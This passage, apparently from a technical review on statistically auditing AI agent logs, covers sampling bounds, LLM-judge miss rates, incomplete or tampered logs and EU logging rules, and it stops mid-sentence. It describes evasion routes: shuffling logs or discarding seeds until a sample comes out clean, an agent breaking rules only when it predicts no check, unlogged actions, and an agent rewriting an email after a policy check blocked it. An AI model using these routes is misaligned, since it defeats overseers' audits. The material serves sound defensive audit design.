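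The auditor must also estimate r and f, usually from a test set with known answers. If the test set has 1,000 clean entries and the reviewer marks ten of them, the uncertainty in f alone adds a standard deviation of about 39 violations. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge was wrong on three of 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a false-mark rate from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the test results along with the data.

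Resampling does not help if the reviewer's error rates on the log differ from those on the test set. Suppose the log contains no violations, and the reviewer wrongly marks 1.5% of its entries rather than the 1% estimated from the test set. The reviewer marks 150 entries, and the corrected estimate is 63 violations instead of zero. The same paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation, and this assumption is the weakest part of the method when violations are rare.

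An auditor who needs only an upper limit on violations doesn't need to know the rate of false marks, f, because false marks can only raise the limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that the reviewer catches at least a known share of violations, say 80%, and divide the usual limit by 0.8. They prove that the resulting limit is valid for independent draws.

The argument also works without replacement if the reviewer would mark at least 80% of the violations in this log. The number of marked entries is then at least 0.8K, so an exact hypergeometric limit of 308 on the marks gives a limit of 385 on K. If the reviewer instead catches each violation independently with probability 0.8, the auditor should use the binomial limit. A hypergeometric count behaves like a sum of independent yes/no variables, and missing some violations at random only lowers their probabilities. Both versions depend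 on the 80% figure, which someone has to measure.

### Measured misses of a language-model judge

Measured catch rates can be far below 80%. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company had a language model score each conversation, and an automated gate decided which ones counted as failures.

The conversations came from a test program, not from customers. For each one, the program drew a scenario, a language (English or Mandarin), a type of user and a length of five to nine user turns. Human reviewers read every conversation, including the agent's tool calls, in consecutive batches, so the study involved no sampling from a fixed log. They recorded a pattern only if it recurred across conversations, which excludes the one-off failures that an auditor of rare violations would care about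 most.

In one batch, the automated check caught two of the nine patterns that people confirmed. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it marked none as failing, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues give 95% intervals for the catch rate of 6% to 55% in the first batch and 0% to 14% in the second. These intervals are only rough indications, because they treat the confirmed defects as a random sample of all defects, which they were not.

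Much of the failure came from the software around the judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the contents of the cart or the order confirmation step. But the scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. An auditor should therefore measure the catch rate of the whole process, up to the verdict that enters the count, because testing the model alone would have given a much higher rate.

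Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction fails here. A gate that flags neither defects nor clean conversations has r = f = 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Because the gate's verdicts don't depend on whether a violation occurred, no correction can recover the violation rate from them.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

If people can judge a random sample reliably, the auditor doesn't have to know r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, let a model label everything and use human verdicts on a sample to correct the model's average. For a log, the estimate of the violation rate is

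(average model label over all N entries) + (average of human label minus model label over the n sampled entries).

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example is a language model that has labelled all 10,000 entries and marked 179 as violations. People then judge a uniform sample of 500. Each violation the model missed adds 1 to the sum of differences, and each false mark subtracts 1. On average, the sample contains one miss and about five false marks. Scaled up to the whole log, the average correction is −79, which lowers the estimate from 179 to 100. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model's labels are, provided the human verdicts are right.

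The precision is another matter. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives its variance under uniform sampling without replacement as

(1 − n/N) × S²/n,

where S² is now the variance of the differences between human and model labels, calculated with N − 1. The model is wrong on 119 entries, more than the 100 violations in the log, so the differences vary more than the human labels do. The standard deviation of the estimate is 47 violations, compared with 43 if the auditor ignores the model altogether.

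A later version multiplies the model's labels by a factor λ between 0 and 1, much as Shekhar and colleagues do with their control variates. The best factor here is about 0.44, which lowers the standard deviation to 35. An auditor without the model would have to read roughly 50% more entries to get the same standard deviation.

Mozer shows that the original estimator is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the version with λ is their generalised regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection. The connection is useful for auditors because survey statisticians developed these estimators for fixed populations.

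The main theory of Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes independent data, but an appendix proves the result for a fixed population from which people label a uniform sample without replacement. The model has labelled every entry, so its average label is known exactly, and only the average difference (human label minus model label) is uncertain. Adding the model's average to any valid confidence interval for that difference gives a valid interval for the violation rate. The model must be final before people judge the sample. The same proof applies if the auditor chooses a multiplier λ beforehand and uses λ times the model's label as the prediction. Choosing λ from the sample is common, but the usual guarantee is then only approximate.

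The choice of interval matters more than the choice of estimator when errors are rare. The appendix gives a normal approximation and an interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is valid at every sample size. If a better model makes only 20 errors in the log, all misses, a sample of 500 contains none of them about 36% of the time. Every difference in the sample is then zero, and the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width around the model's count of 80. The Waudby-Smith and Ramdas interval avoids this mistake, but it has to allow for differences anywhere between −1 and 1, twice the range of the labels themselves.

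For a yes-or-no rule, using the model as a filter can be simpler. With the original model, people could read all 179 marked entries, find the 80 violations there, and use the remaining 321 readings for a uniform sample of the 9,821 unmarked entries. About half the time, that sample contains no violations, and the exact limit for the whole log is 169. If it contains one, the limit is 222, slightly worse than the 206 from a typical uniform sample of 500 entries from the whole log.

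An auditor who compares groups of log entries has to sample each group and correct its rate separately. Suppose the groups are an old and a new version of an agent, and the model wrongly marks 0.5% of the old version's clean entries and 1.5% of the new version's. A single correction calculated from both versions shifts both rates by the same amount, so the new version still looks about one percentage point worse. Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the model's average errors in the two groups, and that labelling more entries does not reduce it.

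## Case reports of incomplete, altered and growing logs

Human reviewers can correct a model's labels only for entries that exist in the log. If an agent deletes a file and nothing records the deletion, no method of sampling the log will let a reviewer find it.

### Actions missing from the log

Suppose the auditor in the running example reads 500 of the 10,000 entries and finds no violations. The exact 95% limit is 58 violations among the recorded actions. But all the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway that another team runs, and the gateway counted 10,200 calls. The other 200 calls have no log entry, and all of them may be violations, so the limit for all 10,200 calls is 258. The confidence level stays at 95% because the number of missing calls is known exactly.

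Without a separate count of the agent's actions, there is no upper limit on violations. The agent may have done nothing beyond the 10,000 entries, or it may have deleted a million more files without leaving a record, and the log would look the same either way. A lower limit on violations needs no adjustment, since unrecorded actions can't undo the recorded violations.

If the gateway also stored what each call did, the auditor can sample the missing calls instead of assuming the worst case. Suppose the auditor reads 100 of the 200 missing calls, drawn at random, and finds no violations. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each part, the upper limits are 71 violations in the log and five among the missing calls, so the total falls from 258 to 76.

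Nian and colleagues define an action coverage rate as the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record. In this example the rate is 10,000/10,200, or 98%, but the missing 2% more than quadrupled the limit. Calculating the rate requires the number of actions that took place, which can't be determined from the log.

### Entries that lack the necessary fields

An entry may record an action but omit too much to be useful, so Nian and colleagues define record fidelity. For each recorded action, they list the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and calculate the share that the record contains. Record fidelity is the average of these shares. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries and results has 100% coverage but close to zero fidelity.

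A log can have high average fidelity and still lack a field the auditor needs. Suppose reconstructing a deletion takes ten fields and the log omits only the file's path. Fidelity is 90%, but nobody can tell whether any deletion was outside the project folder. If five of the 500 sampled entries lack the path and the rest are clean, counting those five as violations raises the upper limit on violations from 58 to 206. If the log never contains the path, the limit can't fall below the number of recorded deletions, however many entries the auditor reads.

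Some rules also depend on earlier steps. In an example from the same paper, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the lookup and the final email can't tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the check.

The paper measures such gaps by the share of execution phases on record and the total length of the missing phases. A worst-case limit depends on the length, because a record of nine phases out of ten may lack a single step or a thousand.

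### Evidence from existing agent systems

Nian and colleagues rate 11 earlier tools and frameworks on five requirements for auditing and find that none meets all five. They base the ratings on the published descriptions and don't measure coverage or fidelity in any real system. The two weakest areas are protection against alteration and the recording of phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

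They also report a security scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Most concern tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan is indirect evidence about logs, and it used the group's own software. A later version of that software produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic triage classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Neither scan measures how many actions a typical log omits.

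There is better evidence that keeping fuller records would add little delay. Another of the group's programs, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, whereas language models usually take seconds to respond. Aegis records only the calls that pass through it, so an auditor would still have to establish that the agent could not make calls any other way.

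Reconstruction after the fact is much weaker. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in the text that agents generate. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens (pieces of words) to the correct agent. This can help assign responsibility for a document, but it can't restore a file path that was never recorded.

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

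A hash chain protects a log by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later edits an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. The operator could hide an edit by recalculating the rest of the chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash. Digital signatures add proof of who supplied the entries. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log protects it only from then on, since someone may have altered it earlier.

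None of this reveals an action that never entered the log. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories. In the first, every action complied with the rule. The second adds one violation, which the agent's software left out of the log. Both histories produce the same entries, signatures and hash chain, so a method that relies only on what the audited party wrote must give the same verdict for both. If the method is sound, it therefore can't confirm that every action complied.

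Zhao also cites a test from a recent preprint, in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own control software keeps. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a second log kept outside the control software revealed all 28. Because the researchers inserted these faults themselves, the test doesn't measure how often such faults occur in real logs.

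The same paper constructs a case in which an independent record reveals an email that isn't in the agent's log. A firm's signed agent log lists three external emails with attachments, while its mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, its log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. The gateway record proves that the email left the firm but doesn't identify the sender. An auditor who wants an upper limit on violations should count the email as a possible violation, but this evidence isn't enough to accuse the agent.

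In the same case, the server that stores approvals lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, and one email from that hour has no approval on file. Zhao calls the verdict on this email undecidable, because a person may have approved it. The auditor should report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

The auditor has to match individual entries in both directions, using an identifier that appears in both records, because comparing totals can miss errors. If a log lacks 200 actions and contains 200 duplicates, its length still matches the gateway's count. The independent record must also be beyond the control of the agent and the team that runs it.

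### Closing the log before drawing the sample

A complete log can still mislead if someone changes it at the wrong time. The following order protects the draw.

1. Write down the rule, what counts as one entry, and how the software will turn a random seed into entry numbers.

2. Close the log and give a copy to someone outside the audited team.

3. Publish the number of entries, N, and a hash of the whole file with the entries in their final order.

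4. Generate the seed in public, for example by rolling dice, and do it only once.

5. Run the software, check that the file still matches the hash, and read the selected entries.

If the seed is chosen before the log is fixed, anyone who can edit the log can run the software and see which 500 entries the auditor will read. In the running example, those entries contain about five of the 100 violations. Swapping those five with clean entries from elsewhere in the log makes the sample clean, and the auditor reports that the log contains at most 58 violations. If the log contained 5,000 violations, about 250 swaps would produce the same report.

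An insider who knows the seed can hide violations without choosing which entries to move, because shuffling the log changes which entries the seed selects. A random sample misses all 100 violations about 0.58% of the time, so the insider can keep reshuffling and expect a clean sample after about 170 attempts. Someone who generates seeds in private can do the same by discarding seeds until one gives a clean sample. The published hash prevents reshuffling, and a single public roll of the dice prevents discarding seeds.

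The hash can reveal changes to the file only if they were made after the hash was published. To check whether anyone removed entries before the log was closed, an auditor needs independent records.

### When the agent learns which actions the auditor checked

Some auditors check actions while the agent is still working. The list of actions then isn't fixed, because the agent or its operator may find out which actions the auditor has checked and behave differently.

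Suppose the auditor checks one randomly chosen action in every block of 20, for 500 checks among 10,000 actions. This design works well on a closed log, where the binomial limit after a clean sample is 59 violations. But a live agent that detects each check can predict that the rest of the block will go unchecked. If it breaks the rule only then, on every remaining action, it commits an average of 9.5 violations per block, or 4,750 in total, and the auditor finds none. Drawing 500 positions uniformly from all 10,000 reveals less to the agent. On average only 19 actions follow the last check, although the agent can also watch for periods when few checks are left.

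Physicists have a similar problem when they test quantum devices. A measurement can destroy the state it tests, so they measure some states and use the others. *An efficient method for spot-checking quantum properties with sequential trials* (Zhang, Seshadri and Knill, 2026) explains that bounds such as Serfling's suit trials that a device prepares together. If the device produces the trials one after another, those bounds require a further assumption, such as that the device has no memory.

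Their own method needs no such assumption. Before each trial, the experimenter decides at random, with a known probability ω, whether to check it. Zhang and colleagues' free-choice assumption is that this decision is independent of the trial's result, given everything that happened earlier. The device's behavior may depend on every past check, but not on whether the current trial will be checked.

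For a yes-or-no rule, a special case of the method has a short proof. Start with a score of 1. A clean action leaves the score alone. If the agent commits a violation and the auditor doesn't check it, divide the score by 1 − ω. If the auditor does check it, set the score to zero. A violation therefore leaves the expected score unchanged:

(1 − ω) × score/(1 − ω) + ω × 0 = score.

The expected score stays at 1 whatever the agent learns. If the auditor finds no violations but u violations went unchecked, the final score is (1 − ω)^(−u). By Markov's inequality, the chance of finding none when at least u went unchecked is at most (1 − ω)^u. For ω = 5%, this bound is 5.1% at u = 58 and 4.8% at u = 59. The 95% limit on unchecked violations is therefore 58, the same as for a closed log.

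This version gives no limit once the auditor finds a violation. The general method is gentler. The auditor chooses a number v between 1 and 1/(1 − ω) beforehand, multiplies the score by v for each unchecked violation, and multiplies it by (1 − (1 − ω)v)/ω for each one found. The expected score still doesn't change. After x violations, the 95% limit on unchecked violations is

(ln 20 + x ln(ω/(1 − (1 − ω)v))) / ln v.

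With v = 1.031, which suits about five violations, the limit after finding five is 243 further violations, or 248 including those five. For a closed log with five violations in a sample of 500, the relative-entropy limit is 250 and the exact limit is 206. After a clean audit, v = 1.031 gives a limit of 98, so choosing v in the expectation of some violations makes the limit looser when the audit finds none.

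Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a given precision and confidence level, the expected number of checks stays constant as the number of trials grows. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 100,000 trials each and checked 10% of the trials. The simulated trials were independent, so the simulations compared how tight the methods are for a well-behaved device, while protection against a reactive device depends on the proof.

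The free-choice assumption fails for an AI agent if a warning or delay reveals an upcoming check. The auditor can avoid this by deciding whether to check an action only after the log has recorded it.

### Logs that grow during the audit

Suppose the auditor reads 500 of 10,000 entries and finds no violations, but the agent adds 2,000 entries in the meantime. The new entries had no chance of selection and could all be violations, so the limit rises from 58 violations for the original log to 2,058 for the longer one.

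The simplest way to audit a growing log is to limit the claim to actions before a fixed time and leave later actions for the next audit. Some entries may arrive late because a computer was offline. Entries that describe actions from before the cut-off but arrive after the log closes count as missing records.

An auditor who wants to cover the new entries can sample them at the same rate. Reading 100 of the 2,000 new entries brings the total to 600 of 12,000, and if all are clean, the binomial limit is 59 violations. This works if the auditor planned both samples in advance and the agent didn't react to the first. If the agent may have reacted, the auditor can use the method for sequential trials, keeping the check probability at 5% throughout. An auditor who reports a new limit after every batch needs a confidence sequence.

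### Duplicates and retries

Logging software sometimes writes an entry twice, for example when it receives no confirmation and sends the entry again. An upper limit on the number of violations is still valid, because the distinct violating actions can't outnumber the entries that describe them. But duplicates can distort the violation rate. Suppose an agent took 5,000 actions, of which 100 were violations, and the software wrote every clean action twice. The log would have 9,900 entries and a violation rate of about 1%, although 2% of the agent's actions were violations.

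The auditor can remove duplicates before closing the log if each action has its own identifier. The auditor can also leave them in and give each copy of a violation a score of 1/c, where c is the number of copies. The scores of its copies then add up to 1, so the total over the log is the number of distinct violating actions. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so the relative-entropy bound applies.

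Retries can look like duplicate records but may be separate actions. An agent that tries to delete a file five times may have failed four times, or it may have deleted five successive versions. The rule should state beforehand whether failed attempts count. If the auditor can't tell from the log whether a record or an action was repeated, they should keep all the entries, because merging them could hide violations.

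### Losses with no known maximum

A random sample of 500 from 10,000 entries has a 95% chance of missing any particular entry, including one with a very large loss. If losses have no known maximum, the missed entry's loss can exceed any finite limit the auditor reports. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, the auditor would have to read 95% of the log.

Hoeffding's, Serfling's and the other range-based bounds can't be used here, because their formulas contain the range b − a. The largest loss in the sample can't stand in for b, since entries outside the sample may have larger losses. A lower limit is still possible. For instance, the method of Zhang and colleagues needs only a known minimum for this, and losses can't fall below zero. For an upper limit, the same method needs a known maximum.

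The maximum loss per entry may come from a source outside the log. If the agent can cause losses only through payments, and its bank rejects any payment above $10,000, then finding no losses in 500 sampled entries limits the total loss to 58 × $10,000, or $580,000. If a list of all payments shows the amounts, the auditor can read every large payment and sample the rest.

Otherwise, the auditor can count the actions that caused losses above some amount instead of adding up the losses. The exact limit applies to a claim such as "At most 58 actions caused a loss above $1,000" because each action either caused such a loss or didn't. The count doesn't measure how large those losses were.

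### Deletion under retention rules

Companies often delete old log entries to save space or protect personal data. Suppose an agent produced 20,000 entries in a year and the company deleted the older half. If a sample of 500 from the surviving 10,000 contains no violations, the upper limit on violations in those 10,000 is 58. The limit for the whole year is 10,058, because every deleted entry could have been a violation.

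The company can avoid this by saving each expiring entry with a probability of 5%, regardless of its content. If the year's log contains K violations, the chance that reviewers find none among the saved entries or in the sample from the newer half is at most 0.95^K. If they find none, the limit for the whole year is 58 violations. Where privacy rules forbid keeping the text, reviewers can judge the selected entries before deletion and keep only the verdicts.

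If the company keeps errors for longer than other entries, the auditor should treat the two groups as separate strata.

An entry can also be deleted after it is drawn but before it is read. The auditor should count such an entry as a violation and never replace it, because replacement would let an operator delete violations from the sample. If one sampled entry is missing and the other 499 are clean, the limit rises from 58 to 92.

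### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 does not require systems to record every action, so a log can comply with the Act and still omit actions that an auditor wants to count.

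Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An auditor who arrives after a year may therefore find that half the record has been lawfully deleted.

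The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

### Draft standards for logging

The details are likely to come from technical standards, which are not yet final. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. According to an official record cited by Zhao, the standard has been listed at stage 50.20, part of the final-draft stage, since 28 August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft of the European edition, is planned for publication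 on 14 June 2027.

A companion European draft, EN 18229-1, is more closely connected to the Act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to become a harmonised standard, which companies could follow to gain a legal presumption of compliance. The draft covers which events to record, logging for monitoring by providers and deployers, and special rules for remote biometric identification. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, described both standards as unfinished in June. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, and Zhao found the draft listed as "under approval" in late September 2026.

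According to Zhao, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not its arguments. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not who the recipient was. Zhao recommends binding each approval to the exact arguments it covers. Another proposal is for every deployment to name a second writer, such as a gateway, for each class of consequential action and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's log.

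## Related entries and claims about later actions

Even a complete and accurate log covers only what the agent has already done. A company that audits an agent usually also wants to know how often the agent will break the rule next month. To estimate that underlying violation rate, the company has to treat the whole log as a sample from a wider process.

### Error from the sample and error from the log

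Call the underlying rate θ. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the error of a sample drawn without replacement into two parts, which for violation rates are

sample rate − θ = (sample rate − K/N) + (K/N − θ).

The first bracket is the error from reading only part of the log. The second is the difference between this particular log and the agent's long-run behavior, and it remains after a full reading. Whatever log the agent produces, the error of a uniform sample averages zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the agent breaks the rule independently at each step, so that σ² = θ(1 − θ), the total variance is

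σ²(1/n − 1/N) + σ²/N = σ²/n.

The finite-population correction appears only in the first term, and adding the second term cancels it. With θ = 1%, sampling accounts for 95% of the variance at n = 500 and none of it at n = 10,000, where the remaining standard deviation is 0.10 percentage points.

The same split explains why both the hypergeometric and the binomial distribution can be right for one sample. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) shows that the count is hypergeometric if we hold the log's verdicts fixed, and binomial if we average over all the logs the process could have produced. An auditor who reads the whole log and finds no violations therefore knows the log's count exactly, but can only put an upper limit of 0.03% on θ. A full reading also can't settle a claim whose threshold is close to θ. If θ is exactly 1%, the log contains fewer than 100 violations about 49% of the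 time.

An auditor could get one interval for θ by computing a margin for each part, allowing 2.5% error for each, and adding the margins. *Pro-Active Inference* instead adds the variances and uses a single normal approximation for large samples. At n = 500 in the running example, this reduces the one-sided 95% margin from about 1.05 to 0.73 percentage points.

### Correlation within sessions

These figures optimistically assume that steps are independent. The 25 entries of a session share a task and instructions, so one misunderstanding can affect all of them. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. If θ is 1% and ρ is 0.5, then when one entry in a session is a violation, any other entry in that session has a 50.5% chance of being one too.

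Let m be the number of entries per session. The variance of a session's violation count is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The last factor is the design effect, which survey statisticians take from a 1965 book by Kish. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.5, it is 13, so if the sessions are independent, 10,000 entries give about as much information about θ as 770 independent entries. At ρ = 1, the factor is 25, and each session counts as a single observation.

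The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Entries read | ρ | From sampling the log | From the log's own variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With ρ = 0.5, the log's own variation becomes the larger source of error in estimating θ once the auditor has read about 714 entries, compared with 5,000 if steps are independent. An auditor who wants to know θ and has already read a thousand entries should therefore look for more sessions before reading more of the same log.

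The sampling column is the same for both values of ρ. If a uniform sample of 500 contains five violations, the limit of 206 for the log holds however strongly the entries are related. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) treat clustering as a matter of study design and criticize the usual reason for adjusting, that outcomes within a cluster are correlated. Uniform draws ignore session boundaries, so a statement about the log needs no adjustment unless the auditor draws whole sessions. A statement about θ needs adjustment because the agent's work adds whole sessions to the log.

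### Finding the right design effect

When sessions differ in length, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish in replacing m with the average length, as a reasonable approximation. For very uneven sessions, this gives too small a factor. Suppose 200 sessions have five entries each and 200 have 45. The average is still 25, but summing the variances session by session gives a factor of 21 instead of 13, because most entries belong to long sessions.

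The value of ρ has to come from data, and measured values vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four language models five times each. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports 360 agent runs on 36 facts, with a correlation of 0.077 and a design effect of 1.69. Neither study measured violations among the steps of one session, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Even ρ = 0.1 matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for that value with clusters of 25.

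The correlation also depends on the claim. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a document experiment in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a claim about the median and about 621 for a claim about the 95th percentile. An auditor with several rules or severity thresholds therefore needs a separate ρ for each.

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives an approximate limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a first-order heuristic because the design effect only approximates a variance. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own violation rate.

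### Clustered standard errors and small samples

An auditor can also estimate the log's own variation without choosing ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when the questions in a language model test come in related groups. To apply this method to a fully read log, the auditor subtracts the log's violation rate from each entry's value, adds up the differences within each session, and squares each session's total. The auditor then adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides it by N to get the standard error.

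If the 100 violations fill four sessions, the clustered standard error is 0.50 percentage points, five times the ordinary standard error of 0.10. If they lie in 100 different sessions, it is 0.09, slightly less than the ordinary one. Miller also found large differences in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

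This method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Even with the 400 sessions in the running example, the method can fail when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions go wrong at every step and the rest are clean. About 9% of 400-session logs will contain at most one bad session, and in those logs the usual 95% upper limit (the log's violation rate plus 1.645 clustered standard errors) falls below the true rate of 1%.

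Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals for success rates on simulated data. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. With 100 independent answers, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With clustered answers, both the ordinary version of these intervals and the clustered version failed on small datasets. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size. It was helped by matching the way they generated the data. They also report that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones under a mismatched prior.

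For independent answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and they consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. This advice suits accuracy scores better than rare violations. After 500 clean entries, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.54%. If the true rate is 0.55%, a sample of 500 is clean 6.3% of the time, so the limit falls below the true rate more often than the intended 5%.

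It is safer to treat the 400 sessions as independent draws and apply the relative-entropy bound to the share of violations in each. For a fully read log with 100 violations, the 95% upper limit on θ is then 2.7%, wherever the violations occur. If all 400 sessions have no violations, the limit is 0.75%, which is 25 times the 0.03% limit that would apply if steps were independent.

### Fixed tasks and new tasks

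*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the US standards agency NIST and introduced in NIST's *New Report*, makes the same distinction between a fixed list and a wider process. It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. In data from 22 language models, intervals for the broader accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the broader set.

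Chance also affects how a model handles a given question, and Keller and colleagues estimate this effect separately. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but they were more consistent across attempts on questions about tables than on questions about logical fallacies.

A log usually holds one attempt at each task. If the auditor can run the agent again on the same 400 tasks, the repeats reduce the variance that comes from differences between attempts, but not the variance that comes from which tasks users happened to bring. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and more repeats can cut it by at most two thirds.

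### The Praxa audit

Creadore and Woakz (2026), in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, examined an export of 8,843 rows from Praxa AI, an agent system. Each row records one attempted tool call and was created between 21 July and 9 September 2026. The paper reports counts, averages and percentiles, but no confidence intervals for a wider population, because the records may share users, tasks, providers, deployments or retries.

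Of the recorded durations, 121 equal the largest number the field can hold, about 24.9 days. All of them belong to calls that the user's device never reported back on, and the database created all 121 rows at the same instant on 6 August. An analyst who treated them as independent slow calls would be far too confident in an estimate of how often such calls occur. Clustered standard errors could not be used because the export omits the identifiers needed to group rows by user or task.

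Creadore and Woakz apply the same reasoning to a smaller test, in which an older version of the software made a forbidden change in all seven fault scenarios. They reproduced the published 95% interval of 65% to 100%, but they don't treat it as evidence about future faults because they found no sign that the seven scenarios were a random sample.

Their refusal is right for claims about later calls but would be too strict for a claim about the table itself. Creadore and Woakz had every row, so they had no sampling error to report. If a question had required human judgment and they had read a uniform sample of 500 rows without finding a violation, they could have stated with 95% confidence that at most 51 of the 8,843 rows were violations. Shared users and retries would not have weakened that statement.

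The statement would cover only the rows as exported. The export ran as separate queries on a live database over about nine minutes, and Creadore and Woakz could not rule out that test traffic was mixed in with real use. They used worst-case limits for the 448 rows that had no duration. Among completed server-observed calls, 98.6% of the recorded durations were 30 seconds or less. The share for all such calls is between 92.8% and 98.7%, depending on the missing values.

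One proposal for future experiments is to treat whole tasks or runs as the units. A company could allow this without exposing anyone by keeping a random code for each user and task in the export.

### Changes in the tasks, the prompt or the model

Every limit on θ so far assumes that later sessions come from the same process as the logged ones. Suppose 90% of the logged entries come from routine tasks, with a violation rate of 0.5%, and 10% come from system maintenance, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is then 1%, as in the running example. If maintenance grows to 40% of later entries, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even though the agent behaves as before within each kind of task.

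If the mix of tasks changes, an auditor can correct for this by estimating the rate for each kind of task separately and weighting the estimates by the new mix. This works only if the rate within each kind stays the same, and a new model or a rewritten system prompt can change it. In that case, a log from the old version supports a claim about the new one only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike.

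Actions that rarely appear in the log are a further problem. Suppose the 10,000 entries include 20 payments, all of them proper. Even if payments are independent of one another, 20 proper payments are compatible with a violation rate of up to 13.9%. If the next version makes payments in half of its steps, payment violations alone could reach 7% of its steps. Running the old version longer would add payments very slowly, and if the old version never made payments, more logging would not help.

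### Adaptive probes

When a log covers the relevant actions poorly, the auditor can run new tests. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose a way to choose these tests, which they call probes. They aim to estimate how well a new agent would perform, using an old agent's log and a small number of probes. Their term "audit blind spots" refers to situations and actions that would be common for the new agent but are rare in the log.

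Performance here means the expected total of a score given at each step, with later steps counting less. The estimate weights each recorded step by how often the new agent would take it, divided by how often it occurs in the combined data. If a step is common for the new agent and rare in the data, its weight is huge and the estimate becomes unstable. Li and colleagues measure this mismatch by

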